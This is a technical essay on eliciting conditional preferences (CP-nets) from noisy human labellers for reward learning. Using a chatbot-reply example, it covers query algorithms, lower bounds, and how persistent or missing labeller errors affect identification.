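# Eliciting conditional preferences from noisy human labellers for reward learning

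## Preferences that depend on other attributes

Reward learning methods give an AI system an objective by asking people what they prefer. Most people can choose between two chatbot replies, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. Developers collect these choices from people called labellers and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each reply a number, called its reward. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) discusses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual way to relate choices to rewards. Under this model, the probability that a labeller picks one reply over another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

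People's preferences about one attribute of a reply, such as its length, often depend on its other attributes. Someone who asks about the dose of a common painkiller probably wants a full answer, but if the chatbot is going to decline, they probably want it to do so in a line or two. A reward model with one fixed bonus for length, fitted mostly to replies that answer, would not capture this reversal and would score a three-paragraph refusal above a one-line refusal.

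There is some direct evidence that reward learning has trouble with preference reversals. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that language models which predict preferences generally benefit from added context (accompanying text such as a system prompt) but sometimes ignore it. It also reports that further training on datasets of preference reversals greatly improved the models' context-specific judgments. The reversals discussed below come from features of the reply itself, so the finding applies to them only by analogy.

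A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents such reversals. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) had in mind recommender systems and product configurators, where ordinary users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply a numerical utility function. To specify a CP-net, users need only give statements of the form "given this, I prefer that".

### A reply with nine attributes

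Suppose nine binary attributes describe a chatbot's reply to the painkiller question. One labeller has the following preferences.

| Attribute | What the labeller prefers | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Response | answering over declining | nothing |
| Length | long over short if the reply answers; short over long if it declines | response |
| Apology | none if the reply answers; one if it declines | response |
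| Wording | plain over technical | nothing |
| Tone | warm over formal | nothing |
| Layout | paragraphs over bullet points | nothing |
| Sources | cited over not cited | nothing |
| Follow-up question | none over one | nothing |
| Worked example | one over none | nothing |

An outcome assigns a value to each of the nine attributes, so there are 2⁹ = 512 outcomes. Two outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute form a swap, and the shared values of the other eight attributes are the context of the swap. Each attribute has 2⁸ = 256 contexts, so there are 9 × 256 = 2,304 swaps. If the labeller could be asked to compare any two outcomes, there would be 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, of which fewer than 2% are swaps.

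Swaps get so much attention partly because they may be easier to judge. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) give the example of a buyer who may struggle to choose between two laptops when each has a nice feature that the other lacks. Laptops that differ in only one feature are simpler to compare. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure it. They also give several other reasons, one of which is that the answers to all swaps determine a CP-net completely. A learner that uses only swaps therefore loses no information about the preference order, though it might finish sooner if it could use any pair.

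When the labeller states a preference for cited sources, the statement does not mean that every reply with sources beats every reply without them. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant a round table against a square table of similar height, wood and price. This is the "all else equal" reading (*ceteris paribus* in the literature), and it has an exact form. Let X be an attribute, let **u** be an assignment of values to the attributes on which the preference over X depends, and let **y** be an assignment to everything else. The statement "given **u**, x over x′" means that

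**y** x **u** ≻ **y** x′ **u** for every possible **y**,

where ≻ stands for "the labeller prefers the left outcome to the right one". For sources, **u** is empty and the preference holds in all 256 contexts. For length, "long over short" holds in the 128 contexts where the reply answers, and the opposite holds in the 128 where it declines.

An attribute is a parent of another if the preference over the second depends on the value of the first. A CP-net is a directed graph with one node for each attribute, an arrow from each parent to each attribute that depends on it, and a preference table at every node. Each table has one entry for each combination of the parents' values. In the labeller's graph, response is the parent of length and apology, and the other six attributes have no arrows. The tables for length and apology have two entries each, and the other seven tables have one each. Alanazi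 and colleagues call the total number of entries, here 11, the size of the network. These entries determine the labeller's preference in all 2,304 swaps. The seven entries in the single-entry tables cover 256 swaps each, and the other four cover 128 each.

The tables stay small only if each attribute has few parents, because each additional two-valued parent doubles the size of an attribute's table. If each of nine attributes has at most one parent and the graph has no cycles (a tree CP-net), the tables hold at most 17 entries in total. Without a limit on parents, a graph without cycles can need 511.

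### Chains of improvements

A CP-net can also order replies that differ in more than one attribute, by chaining improvements that each change a single attribute. For example, the first reply might be a long refusal with no apology and no sources, with the other five attributes held fixed throughout. The labeller prefers refusals to be short and to include an apology, so shortening the reply and adding an apology are both improvements. Turning the refusal into an answer is a third, since the labeller prefers answers when all else is equal. The preferences about length and apology are reversed for answers, so the next two improvements are lengthening the reply and deleting the apology. The last is citing sources. Each step follows the table for the attribute it changes, and because preference is transitive, the final reply is preferred to the first. Length changes from long to short and back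 to long, and both changes are improvements because the preferred length depends on whether the reply is a refusal or an answer.

If a chain of this kind leads from one outcome to another, the second dominates the first. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, for networks without cycles, the tables imply a preference between two outcomes only when such a chain connects them. If no chain runs in either direction, the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that some complete rankings that respect every table entry put the first outcome higher and others put the second higher.

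Incomparable pairs are easy to find. For example, the CP-net does not order a reply that cites sources in technical wording and a reply that uses plain wording and cites nothing, with everything else the same. A chain from the first to the second would have to delete the sources at some point, which is never an improvement. A chain from the second to the first would have to make the wording technical, which is not an improvement either.

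The 11 entries order about 19% of the pairs of outcomes and leave the other 81% incomparable. Response, length and apology have eight combinations of values, and chains order 26 of the 28 pairs of combinations. Adding the eight cases where the combinations are equal gives 34 ways for one combination to be at least as good as another. Each of the six stand-alone attributes allows three ways (both replies have the preferred value, neither has it, or only the better reply has it). Multiplying gives 34 × 3⁶ = 24,786, and subtracting the 512 cases in which an outcome is compared with itself leaves 24,274 ordered pairs out of 130,816. So although the model gets every swap right, it is of limited use for scoring whole replies that differ in several ways at once.

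### Direction without strength

The labeller prefers plain wording and prefers cited sources, but the network generally cannot rank a plainly worded answer without sources against a less plain answer with them, because its table entries record the direction of each preference and not its strength. A numerical utility would settle the comparison, but it would require more information from the labeller.

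There is one exception, which is that a parent attribute takes priority over its children. When the six stand-alone attributes are fixed, the best refusal is short and apologetic. So is the worst answer, because those are the wrong values for an answer. The two replies differ only in response, so the single entry "answering over declining" ranks the worst answer above the best refusal. Every answer therefore beats every refusal, as long as the six other attributes agree. Nobody asked the labeller about this priority. It follows from the all-else-equal reading, and Boutilier and colleagues call it somewhat surprising. The priority applies only over the children, so if the refusal cites sources and the answer does not, the two are incomparable again.

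Assuming that the dependency graph has no cycles is a substantive commitment, and a labeller might reject it. Suppose a labeller prefers a curt, apologetic refusal to a curt, apologetic answer, but prefers a long answer to a long refusal. Their preference between answering and refusing then depends on the reply's style, and their preference over styles also depends on whether the reply answers or refuses, so the graph has a cycle.

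Indifference causes similar trouble. Suppose a labeller does not care whether the chatbot answers or declines and only wants the length to fit. In the example's tables, a long answer then ranks above a short answer, a short answer level with a short refusal, a short refusal above a long refusal, and a long refusal level with a long answer. These preferences form a circle, so no ranking satisfies them all. Boutilier and colleagues suggest either using a network with a cycle or merging the two attributes into one with four values.

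They nonetheless work mostly with networks without cycles, which always have at least one ranking that fits them. They also found it hard to think of natural cyclic cases, since a cycle implies that all the attributes in it are equally important. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, think this is too restrictive. They describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who given red wine wants meat and given white wine wants fish. These preferences are consistent, but no acyclic CP-net reproduces them. The diner seems ordinary, and a labeller who only wants length to fit the response has preferences with the same structure. So the assumption that a labeller's preferences contain no cycles can fail. It holds in the running example because that labeller really does prefer an answer.

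### The cost of using a CP-net

Finding the best outcome is easy when the graph has no cycles. A single pass visits parents before children and gives each attribute its preferred value given the values already chosen. For the labeller above, this yields a long answer with no apology, and every other attribute takes its preferred value. The work grows linearly with the number of attributes. The same pass can handle constraints if the constrained values are fixed first. If company policy forces the chatbot to decline, the pass returns a short refusal with an apology, and the other six attributes again take their preferred values.

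Deciding whether one outcome dominates another can be much harder, because it requires finding a chain, and a chain can change the same attribute several times. For two-valued attributes in a directed tree, Boutilier and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of attributes. For a wider class of acyclic graphs, those with at most one directed path between any two attributes, they prove that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Goldsmith and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete when cycles are allowed, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The chatbot example is a tree CP-net, so these hardness results don't apply to it.

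A developer who only needs to sort a list of candidate replies can often avoid the hard question. For acyclic networks, Boutilier and colleagues show how to order any set of outcomes without contradicting the tables, using a quick check on each pair. But such an order must also rank incomparable replies, and the tables do not justify those rankings.

### Three kinds of unreliable answer

Everything above assumes that the labeller answers each swap correctly. Real labellers make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters a lot. For example, one swap might compare a long refusal with a short one, where both include an apology and match in the other six attributes. The correct answer is "short".

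The labeller may give no answer. Perhaps the two replies look equally good, or the labeller skips the question. The developer then knows which piece of information is missing.

A labeller who misunderstands a question may make a persistent error, wrongly answering "long" every time it is asked. Repeating the question doesn't help, and the wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. Alanazi and colleagues study both missing answers and persistent errors by supposing that an adversary picks in advance the set of questions that go wrong. They call the source of persistent errors a "malicious oracle", though the errors may be honest. They grant that persistence seems unrealistic at first, but argue that a sensible system never repeats a question because doing so annoys people, so it gains nothing from the possibility that a second answer would differ.

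The labeller may also make random errors, which occur independently each time a question is asked. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer then helps, but it requires more questions. Alanazi and colleagues do not consider this kind of noise because they want to identify the network exactly, and they acknowledge that practical applications may need probabilistic models instead.

Both sorts of wrong answer are especially awkward for CP-nets, because the evidence that a preference has a parent is that the labeller's answer changes with the context. The labeller in the example prefers a warm tone in all 256 contexts, but a single wrong answer in one of them looks like a preference over tone that depends on something else. A real dependence can also look like error. If the labeller's preference over length depends on a feature that the nine attributes omit, such as whether the person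 asking sounds frightened, the developer will mistake truthful answers for wrong ones. These apparent mistakes will look persistent if the omitted feature stays the same each time the question comes up, and random if it varies.

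## Finding dependencies by changing one attribute

Suppose the labeller never makes a mistake and will answer any question about two replies. The developer knows the nine attributes but not which ones depend on which, and wants to recover the labeller's CP-net exactly. Asking about all 2,304 swaps would recover it, but the network has only 11 table entries, and far fewer questions can find them if they are well chosen.

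### Questions about pairs and questions about networks

Research on this problem mostly uses two kinds of question, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s. In a membership query, the labeller sees two outcomes and says whether they prefer the first. In an equivalence query, the labeller sees a whole CP-net and says whether it is right. If it is wrong, they must supply a counterexample, a pair of outcomes that the network gets wrong.

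A membership query is the familiar question of which of two replies is better. An equivalence query is much harder to answer. To confirm the network in the example, the labeller would have to read 11 table entries, understand that each covers 128 or 256 pairs of replies, and be sure that none of those pairs is an exception. Alanazi and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect this of people such as the users of an online shop. In the only practical uses they know of, a program answers the queries. In software verification, for example, an automatic checker can test a guess about what a program does.

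Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, consider equivalence queries more useful, because observing people's behaviour can replace them. They describe a robot that picks out evening clothes for its owner using the CP-net it has learned so far. If she changes the white shirt for a red one before she leaves, the two outfits form a swap that the network got wrong. A developer could watch for similar edits to a chatbot's drafts. But a lack of corrections doesn't confirm the network, because the owner sees only the outfits it ranks highest. Similarly, a chatbot that followed the labeller's network would decline only when it had to, so mistakes in the entries about refusals could go unnoticed for a long time.

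Alanazi and colleagues raise a similar worry about equivalence queries. An equivalence query is a guess about a customer's preference between every pair of products, whereas a shop only needs to guess the customer's favourite. They see no obvious practical counterpart to the larger guess, so their algorithms use only membership queries.

### Two opposite contexts

The simpler of their two algorithms assumes a tree CP-net like the labeller's, where each attribute has at most one parent. The developer asks about each attribute in two contexts that differ in all the other attributes. In the example, the contexts could come from these two columns, without the attribute being asked about.

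| Attribute | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Response | answers | declines |
| Length | long | short |
| Apology | none | one |
| Wording | plain | technical |
| Tone | warm | formal |
| Layout | paragraphs | bullet points |
| Sources | cited | not cited |
| Follow-up question | none | one |
| Worked example | one | none |

The developer starts with tone, asking whether the labeller prefers warm or formal in context A and then in context B, where all eight other attributes are different. The labeller says "warm" both times. If tone had a parent, it would be one of those eight attributes. With two-valued attributes and a single parent, changing the parent's value always reverses the preference, since otherwise it would not be a parent. The two identical answers therefore prove that tone has no parent and that the labeller prefers a warm tone in all 256 contexts.

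The labeller prefers a long reply in context A, where the chatbot answers, and a short one in context B, where it declines. Two swaps of the same attribute that receive opposite answers in different contexts form a conflict pair. This pair shows that length has a parent, but not which attribute it is, because the contexts differ in eight ways.

Apology also produces a conflict pair, and the other seven attributes get the same answer twice. This stage takes 18 questions, two for each of the nine attributes.

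### Searching for the parent

The developer could find the parent of length by changing the eight candidates one at a time, but a binary search is faster. Alanazi and colleagues use one from earlier work by Peter Damaschke. The developer starts from context A, where the labeller prefers "long", and switches half of the candidates to their context B values. If the preference reverses, the parent is among the switched attributes; otherwise, it is among the other candidates. The developer then returns the eliminated attributes to their context A values and repeats the search with the remaining candidates.

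| Search question | Attributes switched to context B | Preferred length | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | response, apology, wording, tone | short | response, apology, wording, tone |
| 2 | wording, tone | long | response, apology |
| 3 | response | short | response |

In the third question, the labeller compares a long refusal with a short one. Neither apologises, and both cite sources and include a worked example, which is unusual for a refusal and perhaps hard to write. The only change from context A is from answers to refusals, and the labeller's preference has reversed. The preference about length therefore depends on whether the response is an answer or a refusal. The two test questions already supply the table entries, which are "long" for answers and "short" for refusals.

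Apology also takes three search questions, for a total of 18 + 3 + 3 = 24. These cover about 1% of the swaps, and the answers determine the rest.

With n two-valued attributes and e dependencies, the algorithm needs at most 2n + e log₂ n questions. If each attribute has m values instead of two, the developer uses m contexts and sorts the m values in each one.

The count also depends on the labeller always having a preference. If the labeller might be indifferent, a "no" to "is the warm reply better?" could mean that the formal one is better or that neither is. The developer then has to ask each question in both directions, which doubles the bound.

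The method is economical because each answer stands in for many that the developer never collects, which also makes each wrong answer more costly.

### More than one parent

Two contexts may not be enough if an attribute has two parents. Suppose the labeller wants a follow-up question only after a short answer, so the preference depends on both response and length. Context A contains a long answer and context B a short refusal. The labeller wants no follow-up question in either, and the developer wrongly concludes that the attribute has no parent.

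The developer needs a set of contexts that covers every combination of values for every possible pair of parents, which mathematicians call a universal set. Six contexts are enough for the example. One way to build them is to start with context A and add five more, with each attribute taking its context B value in a different three of the five. There are ten ways to choose three contexts out of five, which is enough for nine attributes. For any two attributes, at least one context has both at their B values, and each attribute also takes its B value in some context where the other does not. Context A, where neither has switched, gives the fourth combination.

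The second algorithm by Alanazi and colleagues uses universal sets and works for any limit k on the number of parents. For each attribute, the developer asks about the swap in every context in the set. If the answers are all the same, the attribute has no parent. If two of them differ, a binary search between those two contexts finds one parent. The developer then sorts the answers already collected into two groups according to that parent's value. If the answers within each group are the same, there are no more parents. Otherwise, the developer searches again within any group whose answers differ.

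For the follow-up question, the first search might find that the answer depends on the response attribute. All refusals get the answer "none", but for the other responses, the answer varies with length. A second search finds this dependence on length.

The binary search needs an adjustment when there may be several parents. Suppose a labeller wants no follow-up question with a long refusal but wants one with a short answer. Starting from the long refusal, neither shortening it nor replacing it with an answer reverses the preference on its own, so a search that undid the first change before trying the second would find nothing. Koriche and Zanuttini's version instead moves from one context to the other in a fixed order, keeps earlier changes in place, and narrows down the point at which the preference flips. They prove that the attribute that changes at that point is always a parent.

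The number of questions is on the order of nU + e log₂ n, where U is the size of the smallest universal set. When the developer allows for k parents, with k at least two, U is at least on the order of 2ᵏ log₂ n and at most about k times that. The number of questions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes, n, but roughly doubles, at least, with each additional parent allowed. The best earlier bound that Alanazi and colleagues found in the literature grew with nᵏ⁺¹.

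The labeller in the running example has no attribute with two parents, but a developer who wanted to allow for that possibility would have to ask 9 × 6 = 54 questions in the test stage instead of 18. With the two searches, the total could reach 60.

### How close the algorithms come to the minimum

A cleverer method might need fewer questions, but Alanazi and colleagues use the teaching dimension to put a lower limit on the number. A teacher who knows the labeller's CP-net could show a student a list of swaps with their answers. The list is complete when only one network in the class under study fits it. Each network has a shortest complete list, and the teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these.

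No method of asking membership queries can guarantee finishing in fewer questions than this, because once a developer has identified the network for certain, the questions and answers so far form a complete list that the teacher could also have used.

For tree CP-nets with two-valued attributes, the teaching dimension is 2n, or 18 for the nine attributes in the example. A labeller with no dependencies requires all 18 answers. For each attribute, the teacher must rule out the eight others as parents, which takes at least two answers because each candidate must appear with both of its values. The tree algorithm uses exactly 18 questions for this labeller, so it is optimal in that case. For other labellers, it needs up to three more questions per dependency, or up to 42 in total when eight of the nine attributes have a parent.

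Counting the possible networks gives a higher minimum number of questions for nine attributes. By Cayley's formula, there are 10⁸ ways to give each attribute at most one parent without creating a cycle. Each attribute then has two possible preference tables, for a total of 10⁸ × 2⁹ networks, or about 51 billion. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining networks, so any method needs at least 36 questions for some labeller. The algorithm needs at most 42, which is close to this minimum.

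With no limit on the number of parents, the teaching dimension rises to 2,304, which is every possible swap. The labeller with no dependencies is again the hardest to identify, because a preference might reverse in just one of 256 contexts and the teacher has to rule out each possibility. Networks with as many dependencies as possible need only 511 answers, one for each table entry, because no more dependencies can be added. The tree algorithm's savings therefore depend heavily on the assumption that each attribute has at most one parent. As the follow-up question shows, the 18 test answers may not reveal that this assumption is false.

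A developer who can accept a few mistakes could also ask about randomly chosen swaps, though the tree algorithm leaves no error. Alanazi and colleagues calculate that the number of random swaps needed to learn an approximately correct tree CP-net grows with n at the same rate as the number the tree algorithm needs, within a factor of about log n. It also grows in inverse proportion to the error the developer will accept, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of questions.

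### What equivalence queries would add

Koriche and Zanuttini had larger problems in mind, such as recommender systems that can describe products with thousands of attributes, only a small fraction of which matter to any one user. Their networks have no table for an attribute the user does not care about. They wanted the number of questions to depend mainly on the size of the user's network and very little on the number of irrelevant attributes.

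They prove that equivalence queries alone cannot do this. The proof uses networks in which one attribute has about log₂ n parents. The preference over that attribute goes one way when all the parents have a particular value and the other way otherwise. The parents can be chosen in a great many ways, and whatever network the developer proposes, the labeller can truthfully give a counterexample that eliminates only a tiny share of these choices. The number of proposals needed therefore grows faster than any polynomial in n.

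This is a worst case because it assumes the labeller always gives the least informative counterexample. They prove a similar result for trees when a counterexample can be any pair of outcomes.

Equivalence queries are much more useful when combined with membership queries. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm begins with an empty network. In the chatbot example, the labeller might object that a long answer is better than a short one. The developer then adds the entry "long over short", with no conditions, and stores the pair. Later the labeller objects that a short refusal is better than a long one, which contradicts the entry. The two objections form a conflict pair, and the developer uses a binary search with membership queries to find that the preferred length depends on the response. The developer then splits the entry in two and presents the revised network.

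Each counterexample leads to at least one new table entry or one new parent. If the labeller's network has s table entries and e dependencies, the developer needs at most s + e + 1 equivalence queries, the last of which gets a "yes". The searches add about log₂ n membership queries per dependency, so the total is at most s + e log₂ n + e + 1.

For the running example, this comes to about 20 questions, slightly fewer than the tree algorithm's 24, but up to 14 of the 20 require the labeller to check a whole network.

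The advantage is much greater when most attributes are irrelevant. If there were 1,000 attributes and the labeller cared only about the original nine, the bound would rise to about 34, while the tree algorithm would have to allow for indifference and could need about 4,040. Alanazi and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on membership queries alone can avoid this growth. If a labeller is indifferent to everything, the correct network is empty and one equivalence query confirms it, but a developer who can only ask about pairs has to check every attribute.

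Koriche and Zanuttini also argued that their algorithm is close to optimal, but one step of the argument later turned out to be wrong. They relied on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers fits some network in the class. By a general theorem, the number of queries needed by any method using both kinds of query is at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.42, times the VC dimension. They did not know the exact VC dimension, so they used a lower bound for it.

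Alanazi and colleagues show that this lower bound is too high when attributes can have many parents. For nine attributes with no limit on parents, the bound is more than 900, while the true VC dimension is 511. The mistake seems to come from assuming more table entries than a network without cycles can hold. The algorithm still works, and its query count remains correct. With the corrected figures, the count exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most about 0.58 times the VC dimension, plus roughly one binary search per dependency.

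### Comparing outcomes that differ in several ways

All of these algorithms ask the labeller only about swaps. Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, allow questions about any two outcomes because they believe this better reflects the settings in which people often make decisions. Their example is a customer buying a guitar. Two guitars in a shop may well differ in brand, body and colour at once.

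Their method begins by asking for a general preference about each attribute, such as "do you usually prefer long or short replies?" The answers form an initial network with no dependencies. The labeller in the example has no good answer to the question about length, because the table is evenly split between long and short. The simulated users in their experiments choose at random in such cases.

The method then refines this network by asking about random pairs of outcomes that differ in the attribute under study and usually in others too. The user can prefer either outcome or neither. For each attribute, the program looks for a preference table that fits all the answers so far, trying no parents first, then one, then two, up to a fixed limit. The developer sets how many relevant comparisons must support a table before the program accepts it. Only attributes with accepted tables can become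 parents, which prevents cycles. If the program accepts no table for an attribute, that attribute keeps its general preference from the first stage.

The method always produces a usable network, and its running time is polynomial in the number of attributes when the limit on parents is fixed. It may not find the right network, but Guerin and colleagues only want one that predicts most of the user's choices.

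They tested this on randomly generated CP-nets, each standing in for a user, and compared the learned network with the original on pairs of outcomes. For networks with up to seven attributes they checked every pair, and for larger ones they sampled 20,000 pairs. They report that the two networks agreed on a high percentage of comparisons not used in learning.

That result supports the search method more than the case for unrestricted comparisons. The experiments used only simulated users, who followed their CP-nets perfectly, so they could not show whether people find unrestricted comparisons more natural. The scoring also left out pairs that the original network does not order. In the chatbot example, this would exclude about 81% of all pairs, including many on which a real labeller might have firm opinions.

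There are also reasons to use only swaps. The answer to a swap concerns exactly one entry in one table. If the labeller prefers a warm reply with sources to a formal reply without them, the reason could be the tone, the sources, or both. This ambiguity also makes the computation harder. Alanazi and colleagues point out that checking a proposed network against a list of answered swaps takes linear time, while the same check is NP-hard for arbitrary pairs. Swaps may also be easier for people to judge. Koriche and Zanuttini cite Green and Srinivasan's observation that users can compare outcomes meaningfully if they differ in very few attributes.

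Alanazi and colleagues concede that many real applications probably involve arbitrary pairs, which their results do not cover. For a tree CP-net with nine attributes, though, asking about arbitrary pairs could save at most six questions in the worst case. The minimum of 36 yes-or-no questions applies to every kind of pair, and the tree algorithm never needs more than 42.

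## Wrong answers that stay the same when repeated

The tree algorithm recovers the labeller's network from 24 answers, and a single wrong one can spoil the result. Suppose the labeller prefers a warm tone in every context but misreads the second question about tone and answers "formal" in context B, the short refusal in technical wording. This answer and the "warm" from context A look like a conflict pair, so the developer starts searching for a parent that does not exist. The labeller correctly answers "warm" to all three search questions, and each answer eliminates the attributes that the developer has just switched. The search ends at a candidate that the developer never switched, perhaps the worked example. The resulting network then makes 128 wrong predictions, because it ranks a formal tone above a warm one in every reply without a worked example.

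The developer could detect this mistake with one more question, about tone in a context that differs from context A only in the worked example. The labeller would still say "warm", and no network with at most one parent per attribute would then fit all the answers. The developer would know that there was an error, but not which answer contained it. Asking about tone in context B again would not help, because the error is persistent and would recur.

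### Labellers who skip questions and labellers who misread them

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) gave the standard definitions of persistent bad answers in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. They had in mind a failed attempt by Lang and Baum to build a system that recognised handwritten digits by asking people about images. The method kept presenting blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were too inconsistent to use.

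A limited labeller replies "I don't know" to a fixed set of questions and answers all the others correctly. A malicious labeller differs only in answering the fixed set wrongly. In the version that Alanazi and colleagues apply to CP-nets, the developer doesn't know which questions are in the set or how many there are. Learning from a malicious labeller is at least as hard as learning from a limited one, because a developer who can handle wrong answers can also handle missing ones by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess.

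Angluin and colleagues point out that any method designed for persistent errors also works for errors that vary, because the developer can record the first answer to each question and reuse it. The reverse does not hold, so persistent errors are the harder case. To correct them, the developer has to ask different questions whose true answers are related.

In their work on wrong answers, Angluin and colleagues assume that equivalence queries still get correct replies, so a counterexample can expose a mistake that the membership queries missed. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, which is motivated by language models, similarly assumes that answers to individual questions are fixed and possibly wrong, but that counterexamples are always valid. This seems optimistic for a human labeller, because someone who misreads refusals when comparing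 two replies will probably also misread them when reviewing a whole network. Alanazi and colleagues don't use equivalence queries, so only the same labeller's other answers can correct a wrong one.

Alanazi and colleagues are also stricter about missing answers, because they require the whole network to be right. In one version of the older model, the final result may be wrong on any question that received an "I don't know", on the reasoning that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the program classifies it. The stricter standard suits the chatbot better, because a labeller might skip the questions about refusals out of boredom, and the chatbot's refusals would still have to be some length.

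### How bad answers can hide a preference

Some sets of bad answers make the task impossible, even for a developer who asks about every swap. The labeller from the running example wants long answers and short refusals. Suppose a second labeller has the same preferences, except that they want refusals to be long too. The two disagree only about the 128 swaps that compare a long refusal with a short one.

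Suppose both labellers reply "I don't know" to all 128. Their answers to all 2,304 swaps are then identical, so no procedure can distinguish them. Wrong answers have the same effect. If the first labeller gets all 128 wrong, they say "long" every time, as the second labeller does when answering truthfully.

Wrong answers to the 128 questions, about 5.6% of all swaps, do so much damage because those questions are the only evidence for one table entry, "short over long if the reply declines". An entry for an attribute with k parents applies when those parents have particular values. The other n − 1 − k attributes can take either value, so the entry covers 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ swaps. Alanazi and colleagues prove that once an adversary can corrupt that many answers, no algorithm can learn every network with up to k parents per attribute, whether the labeller is limited or malicious.

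A malicious labeller can cause the same confusion with half as many bad answers. Suppose the first labeller misreads only the refusals in technical wording, and wrongly says "long" in 64 swaps. The second labeller would give the same answers if they were wrong about the other 64, the refusals in plain wording. Both explanations involve 64 mistakes, so the developer can't decide between the networks by choosing the one that requires fewer mistakes.

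The numbers shrink quickly as attributes are allowed more parents. If an attribute may have two parents, 64 missing answers can hide an entry, and if it may have three, 32 can. With no limit, a single bad answer is enough, because tone can have all eight other attributes as parents and its table can have a separate entry for every context. The developer then can't tell whether one stray "formal" is a slip or a real exception.

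So a developer can dismiss an odd answer as a mistake only after deciding that preferences don't get that complicated. Alanazi and colleagues don't think this is much of a loss. They suggest that when a preference seems to depend on many attributes, one might worry about overfitting and prefer a simpler network that is only approximately right.

### Asking about neighbouring contexts

To correct these errors, Alanazi and colleagues propose asking about the same swap in slightly different contexts. Each swap has n − 1 neighbours, each comparing the same two values with one attribute of the context changed. The developer takes the majority answer among the neighbours as the answer to the original question.

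The third search question in the tree algorithm compares a long refusal with a short one, and the correct answer is "short". The swap has eight neighbours. One adds an apology, another makes the wording technical, another removes the sources, and so on. Seven of the eight are still refusals, so the correct answer remains "short". The eighth changes the response, which is the parent of length, from a refusal to an answer, and there the labeller prefers "long". A labeller who makes no mistakes therefore votes 7 to 1 for "short".

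Wrong answers do the most harm when they fall among the seven. One makes the vote 6 to 2 and two make it 5 to 3, which both still give the right result, but a third ties it at 4 to 4. The method can therefore tolerate two wrong answers among the eight neighbours of any swap.

The same reasoning gives the general rule. Changing an attribute that is not a parent never alters the true answer, so at least n − 1 − k of the n − 1 neighbours have the same true answer as the original swap. If b of these receive wrong answers, n − 1 − k − b correct votes remain, and this number has to be more than half of n − 1. The condition that Alanazi and colleagues state is

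b ≤ ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine attributes and one parent, this is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The condition is exact when n is odd. When n is even there are no ties, and the vote can survive one more wrong answer than the formula allows.

Missing answers are easier to deal with than wrong ones, because the developer only needs the neighbours when the labeller says "I don't know" to the original question, and a missing vote does not count for the wrong side. At most k neighbours have the opposite true answer, so 2k + 1 replies are enough for a correct majority, and up to n − 2 − 2k can be missing. In the example, five of the eight can be missing, because the remaining three split 2 to 1 in favour of the correct answer at worst.

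| Parents allowed per attribute | Missing answers tolerated among 8 neighbours | Wrong answers tolerated among 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

With four parents, the vote can tie even if the labeller never makes a mistake, because four of the eight neighbours may truly have the opposite answer. Alanazi and colleagues therefore require n to be greater than 2k + 2.

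If these limits hold around every swap, each vote gives the correct answer, and the algorithms for reliable labellers work without any other change. However, the developer must ask up to eight questions for each original one. The 24 questions for the running example become 192, or slightly fewer if the developer reuses answers where neighbourhoods overlap. That is still only about 8% of all the swaps, but it is a lot to ask of one person comparing near-identical replies about painkillers. With a limited labeller, the number may be much lower, since the developer asks the extra questions only when an answer is missing.

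### When mistakes cluster

The guarantee depends on where the bad answers fall. Alanazi and colleagues describe the favourable case as one where they are "reasonably spread out". Suppose that persistent wrong answers affect 128 of the 2,304 swaps, chosen at random. This is the same number that made learning impossible above. Without voting, the tree algorithm needs all 24 answers to be right, which happens about a quarter of the time. With voting, it recovers the correct network at least 94% of the time. The formal guarantee does not cover this case, because we would expect around 18 swaps to have three or more wrong answers among their neighbours. But the algorithm relies on only 24 votes, and it will usually not need a vote on any of those swaps.

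Real misreadings are unlikely to be scattered like this, because one cause tends to affect many similar questions. For example, the chatbot's refusals might open with general information about painkillers, which leads the labeller to mistake them for answers. The labeller then says "long" for all 128 refusals when asked about length. If the developer checks the third search question by asking about its neighbours, the labeller says "long" for all eight, which is wrong for the seven refusals and right for the one answer. This 8 to 0 vote for the wrong value looks more convincing than the 7 to 1 vote of a labeller who makes no mistakes, and the developer concludes that the preferred length doesn't depend on the response.

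The handwritten digits suggest that this worry is realistic. The images people found hard were near the boundary between two digits, and such images resemble one another. For the chatbot, the hard cases might be the odd combinations that the tree algorithm queries, such as refusals with a worked example.

A cluster much smaller than 128 can still make the vote return the wrong answer. Suppose the labeller misreads a refusal only when it is technical, formal and laid out in bullet points. This affects 16 of the length swaps, or 0.7% of all swaps. For any of these 16, changing the wording, tone and layout in turn gives refusals that the labeller reads correctly, which produces three votes for "short". Changing each of the four attributes unrelated to the misreading produces four wrong votes for "long". Changing the response produces a truthful vote for "long", so the wrong value wins 5 to 3.

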